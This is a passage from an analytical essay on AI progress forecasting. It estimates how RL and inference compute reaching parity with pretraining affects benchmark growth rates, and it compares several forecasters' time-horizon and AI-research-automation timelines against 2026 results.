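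Parity directly lowers only $g_R$, from about 3 to 0.6, and it lets $g_P$ recover. It could also indirectly slow the other two, because models may need training on long answers to use them well and new methods take more compute to test on large runs.

The table gives an illustration for three periods. Each cell shows the growth rate and the points it adds.

| Source of progress | Points per tenfold increase | Before 2024 | Catch-up years | After parity |
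|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 8.6 | 0.6 → 5.2 | 0.1 → 0.9 | 0.6 → 5.2 |
| RL compute | 2 | 0 | 3 → 6.0 | 0.6 → 1.2 |
| Inference compute per task | 4 | 0 | 1 → 4.0 | 0.36 → 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 8.6 | 0.36 → 3.1 | 0.36 → 3.1 | 0.36 → 3.1 |
| Total points a year | | 8.3 | 14.0 | 10.9 |

The return on pretraining comes from the Llama models that Ho and colleagues studied. Algorithms have the same return by definition. Their growth of 2.3-fold a year lies between the two long-run estimates, 2.1-fold and 2.8-fold. Pretraining hardly grows in the catch-up years because OpenAI's loss hardly moved. The returns on RL and inference are guesses, chosen to make the catch-up add up to 14.

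These guesses don't change the total much. RL and inference together add 10 points a year in the catch-up column. If all 10 came from RL, the total after parity would be 10.3 points a year, and if all 10 came from inference, it would be 11.9. The total depends far more on pretraining and algorithms, which parity doesn't directly limit.

### Why the old rate is not a floor

The pre-2024 rate of progress was the result of particular conditions. Pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year, methods were improving about twofold to threefold a year, and companies were getting little from RL or long answers. People who expect the fast period to end often assume that progress will fall back to that rate, as if it were AI's natural speed.

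If pretraining and algorithms contribute as much after parity as they did before reasoning models, progress will be somewhat faster than it was then, because RL and inference still add a little. If useful pretraining stalls again, as it did at OpenAI until early 2026, the total in the table falls to 6.6 points a year, which is below the old rate of 8.3 even with the gains from reasoning models.

Slower growth in compute could have the same effect later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that by 2030 the AI industry is on track to buy a huge fraction of all chips and memory produced. After that, it can no longer grow by taking chips from phones, games and other uses. If pretraining and RL compute only doubled each year and compute per task stopped growing, the total would be 6.3 points.

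Estimates of the old rate also range from about 6 to 8.3 points a year, depending on where the data start, so a forecaster who assumes a return to that rate has to specify which estimate they are using.

### Four assumptions about the rate

The next table shows how fast algorithms would have to improve to produce each rate, assuming the other three terms keep their post-parity values, which together add 7.8 points a year.

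| Assumption | ECI points a year | Yearly improvement in algorithms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the pre-2024 rate | 6 | None, and another term must also shrink |
| Intermediate rate | 10–11 | About twofold |
| 2024–2026 rate continues | 14 | About fivefold |
| Further acceleration | 25 | About a hundredfold |

The intermediate rate requires the fewest unexpected changes. It would hold if methods keep improving as they have since 2012, compute keeps growing, and pretraining keeps the gains it recovered in 2026.

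Sustaining a gain of 14 points a year requires methods to improve about twice as fast as their long-run average, measured in orders of magnitude, unless larger gains from pretraining make up some of the difference.

The last row uses the pace between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. That pace would require methods to improve a hundredfold a year, which is hard to believe even with AI's help, so something temporary probably contributed to it. The Llama-based return could also be too low for current models, but even a return of 10 points, near the top of Ho and colleagues' range, would require methods to improve more than thirtyfold a year. A forecaster who expects acceleration might instead start at 14 points a year and let the rate rise as AI does more of the research.

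### From a rate to a date

If models gain 14 points in a year instead of 6, they end the year 8 points further ahead. Those 8 points would have taken 1.3 years at the old rate, so one fast year permanently brings later milestones forward by 1.3 years. If the old rate was 8.3 points a year, the same fast year brings them forward by only about eight months.

The time horizon gives a similar figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, or 2.8 times a year. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it doubles 1.7 times a year. A year at the faster rate therefore adds about one extra doubling, which would take about seven months at the long-run rate. The comparison is rough because the long-run rate is based on an older set of tasks.

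The choice of rate matters more for distant milestones. The table gives the years needed to gain 14, 28 or 56 ECI points. For comparison, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Assumed rate | 14 points | 28 points | 56 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 14 for one year, then 6 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 10 points a year | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 14 points a year | 2.0 × ½ = 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
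| 14 at first, growing by half each year | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The forecast date for a target 14 points away is the same whether the fast pace lasts one year or forever, but for a target 56 points away the two assumptions give dates four years apart.

After a level shift, models keep the lead they gained over the old trend line. Two fast years produce a lead of 16 points, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown but extends the old line from 2024 will predict every later milestone 2.7 years too late.

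Forecasts should add some gains to the starting level, not to the rate of progress. Wiblin cites a finding by Redwood Research that AI's cost on METR's tasks has stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost. A company could therefore use about 30 times as much inference compute on an important task before a person became cheaper. At the return given in the first table, the extra compute would produce a one-time gain of about 6 points.

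Averaging the rates can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks 6 and 14 points a year are equally likely. At the average rate of 10, a target 28 points away takes 2.8 years, but the average of the two waiting times is 3.3 years. The forecaster expects neither figure, since the target arrives after 2.0 years at the faster rate and 4.7 at the slower one. Keeping both cases, with their probabilities, shows this uncertainty much better than a single date.

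### Forecasts that expected the fast pace to fade

Vladimir Nesov made a version of the catch-up forecast shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. He thought the faster growth in time horizons plausibly came from RL compute catching up with pretraining compute, which he believed it had almost done for Grok 4. He estimated that if the boost ended soon, it would move the seven-month trend forward by less than a year in total.

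Nesov was also unsure that the old trend would continue. He expected compute to keep growing through 2026, but the trend would need 5-gigawatt data centres by 2028, at about $200 billion each, and he had heard too little about them to be confident about growth after 2026. He expected that between 2030 and 2032 models would reach the level the old trend predicted for 2030, so slower growth in compute could cancel out the entire gain from RL.

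The boost lasted longer than this estimate allowed for. On METR's enlarged task collection, GPT-5's horizon is roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, has a central estimate of 12 hours. That is an increase of 1.8 doublings, compared with 0.9 on the old trend, so the lead over that trend grew by about another six months. The measurement is very uncertain, though. At the bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 would be slightly behind where the old trend would have taken it from GPT-5's horizon.

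In his update after GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, slightly faster than in 2024 and slower than in early 2025. At that rate, the horizon would reach two weeks around the start of 2028. He thought the 2025 data were consistent with a one-time bump from o3 followed by roughly the historical pace.

He didn't model RL compute separately, but he gave it some weight. He wrote that progress could slow because RL on a fixed pretrained model may have diminishing returns, and GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because he also thought the 2025 results made a fairly fast long-run trend more credible.

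At his rate, the horizon would have reached about 7.4 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, compared with METR's central estimate of 12 hours. By the spring of 2026 he had moved closer to the forecasters with shorter timelines, according to a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that appears to be his. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of what seems to be his next revision, puts his probability for the end of 2028 at around 30%, which more than reverses the cut he made after GPT-5. According to the same summary, he sees judgement improving two to three times more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

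METR's January 2026 revision prompted another catch-up forecast on LessWrong. Its author calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.5 months, compared with 3.3-fold a year on the old trend. The author's best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute.

Even so, the median in this forecast was only three years to AGI (AI that broadly matches human ability). Two years at the faster pace add about 3.4 extra doublings, which makes horizons ten times longer and brings later progress forward by two years. A forecaster can therefore fully accept that the gains were a one-time catch-up and still expect powerful AI soon.

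The author expected progress to return fully to its old pace only in 2027, so that could still happen. The slowdown expected for 2026 did not show up in the ECI's record scores. The author also thought that AI might double the speed of companies' internal research once horizons reached about six months. METR's October assessment suggests that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed by then, when METR could measure horizons only in hours or days. If METR is right about the cause, AI began speeding up research much sooner than this forecast assumed.

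### Cotra's horizon forecast

In January 2026, Cotra also compromised between the two trends when she forecast a 24-hour record by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because she couldn't tell whether the recent faster growth would last. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. She didn't make a separate assumption about RL compute.

Going from January's five-hour record to a 24-hour horizon in a year means doubling about every 5.3 months. Continuing the 131-day trend would have given about 34 hours, which is still inside her range. Her median was low mainly because she gave the older trend so much weight.

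She admitted in March that this was much too conservative, noting that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

That implies one doubling every 2.8 months or less, faster than any of METR's trends. Part of her reasoning is that a month-long software project is much easier to divide into smaller pieces than a one-hour task. An AI that reliably completes tasks of a week or two might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them among many copies, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching improvement in the underlying model.

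### The AI Futures Model and Popst's objection

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more detailed model in December 2025. It predicts when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model tracks effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in methods. It assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months and had no separate term for RL compute.

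Matheus Popst objected that the authors had ignored a temporary acceleration. He argued that companies were expanding methods that had started very small but are much more expensive to scale. Growth in the ECI had sped up at least 18 months before coding agents could plausibly have helped researchers, so AI-assisted research couldn't explain the speedup. He also thought that paying experts to write training data produced one-time gains, and that pretraining had slowed badly since GPT-4.5.

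One of the model's authors replied that the uncertainty about the present doubling time already covered this possibility, and that 5.5 months was slower than the recent trend. The author also generally trusted extrapolated trends more than arguments about individual causes. This is only a partial answer, because a somewhat lower rate allows on average for some of the growth being temporary but spreads the slowdown over the whole forecast. If RL growth ends on a particular date, progress should be fast until then and slower afterwards.

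Popst also worried about cost, suggesting that a company might first build an Automated Coder in 2031 but be unable to use it economically until 2035. The author replied that the definition already requires reasonable cost, so the arrival date in the model would be 2035.

Popst's description of RL has held up well, since RL compute can't have kept growing at its early pace. He was less accurate about pretraining. Another commenter had replied that pretraining had only paused while companies expanded RL and would matter again. A few weeks later, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly.

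In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) replaced the forecasters' cautious doubling time with estimates of 4 months from Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 months from Eli Lifland. It cited METR's expanded task collection and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

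The doubling time alone can change a forecast by years. A horizon has to double 11 times to grow from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 6.4 years if each doubling takes 7 months, 5.0 years at 5.5 months, 4.1 years at 4.5 months and 3.7 years at 4 months.

### From time horizons to coding speed

In August the group changed its main method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

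The problem of temporary growth remains. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that uplift minus 1 was doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos had put Anthropic above its usual trend. They corrected for an unusually large model but not for RL.

The full model now sets the ECI's current growth at 15 points a year, from a starting level of 161. It assumes that the ECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

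$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{training compute} \times \text{software efficiency})$$

In this formula, any past gain that growth in training compute can't explain counts as software progress. If a temporary rise in RL compute produced some of the 15 points, the model counts that part as a lasting improvement in methods. Progress in the model slows when total compute or the number of researchers grows more slowly, but reaching parity has no separate effect.

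So far this omission hasn't made the forecast rate too high. Starting from 161 in mid-August, a gain of 15 points a year would give 164 to 165 by early November, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.

In November the group shifted towards expecting further acceleration. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive in the group, had given even odds that one would arrive by the end of 2028.

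The change reflects the recent pace of progress as well as faster future acceleration. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement at the recent pace already gives a date between July and September 2027. When the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median moved to February 2027. Also requiring that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May made the predictions later. Both the extrapolation and the filtered simulations depend on the recent pace lasting, and the simulations also depend on METR's view that AI caused it. If Anthropic's speed-up came from RL that arrived late, these forecasts would be weakened the most.

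The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. They expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay later milestones unless help from AI itself made up the difference, so they didn't simply extend the measured pace.

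### A simpler model with a steady software rate

Thomas Kwa avoided time horizons in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) because he thought they were too poorly defined. In the AI Futures Model, a single parameter for whether successive time-horizon doublings get easier could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

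Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. At the return estimated from the Llama models, that growth would add about 10 ECI points a year, an intermediate rate. Kwa included no separate term for RL, so the fivefold figure includes any temporary gain from it.

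The share of AI research that AI can automate, $f$, then follows an S-shaped curve:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln E - \ln E_{1/2})\big)$$

$E$ is effective compute, $E_{1/2}$ is the amount at which AI can automate half of the research, and $v$ sets how quickly better models lead to automation. Kwa's range for $1/v$ is 1.5 to 4.2. If $1/v$ is 3 and effective compute grows steadily at 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 5.4 years. If software efficiency grows only 2.3-fold a year, close to its long-run rate, it takes 7.7 years. Mistaking a temporary software rate for a lasting one would put the date of 99% automation about two years too early. These estimates leave out any speed-up from automation itself.

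Kwa's simulations include that speed-up and give a median in 2032. He expected almost any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. He doubted it would stall mainly because companies had already scaled pretraining, several kinds of RL, and inference, and one or two more such methods could keep progress going. This argument is close to the new-trend reading.

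Later evidence is mixed. Kwa estimated that AI could automate 25–50% of AI research in January 2026, and OpenAI's 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks in October fits that range. But in his model, the tenfold labour speed-up that Cotra inferred for Anthropic would require 90% automation. Even if automation started at 50% in January and grew steadily with the fastest value of $v$, it wouldn't reach 90% until about April 2027. Either Anthropic has automated much more research than the model implies, or AI is helping less than METR thinks. Kwa hasn't been able to test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

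### How the assumed rates compare with 2026

The table shows the record that each assumed doubling time implies a year after the five-hour record of January 2026. For Cotra's two forecasts, the doubling time is instead calculated from the predicted record.

| Forecast | Doubling time | Record after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend, as Nesov expected after the RL boost | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 170 days | 22 hours |
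| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 5.5 months | 23 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 5.3 months | 24 hours |
| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months | 32 hours |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months | 40 hours |
| Recent pace in the LessWrong forecast, if it continued | 3.5 months | 54 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Under 2.8 months | Over 100 hours |

If time horizons double every seven months, going from five hours to 12 takes almost nine months. Anthropic's models made that gain in two and a half months, according to METR's central estimates. The slower forecasts therefore look too low, but METR's tasks can't reliably distinguish between estimates above 16 hours, which matter most now.

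Other measures also favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own and other people's predictions over 18 months. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

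Todd traces much of his error to early 2025, when he often set forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but progress stayed on the faster one. He stopped averaging the two trends by the end of the year, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

His scorecard is a good reason not to discount the recent rate heavily when forecasting the next year. It is weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030, because all these forecasts cover the same short period, so one unusually good run for AI would make every cautious forecaster wrong. The results also come mostly from mathematics and coding. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so a rate that fits benchmarks well may still be too fast for forecasts of economic change.
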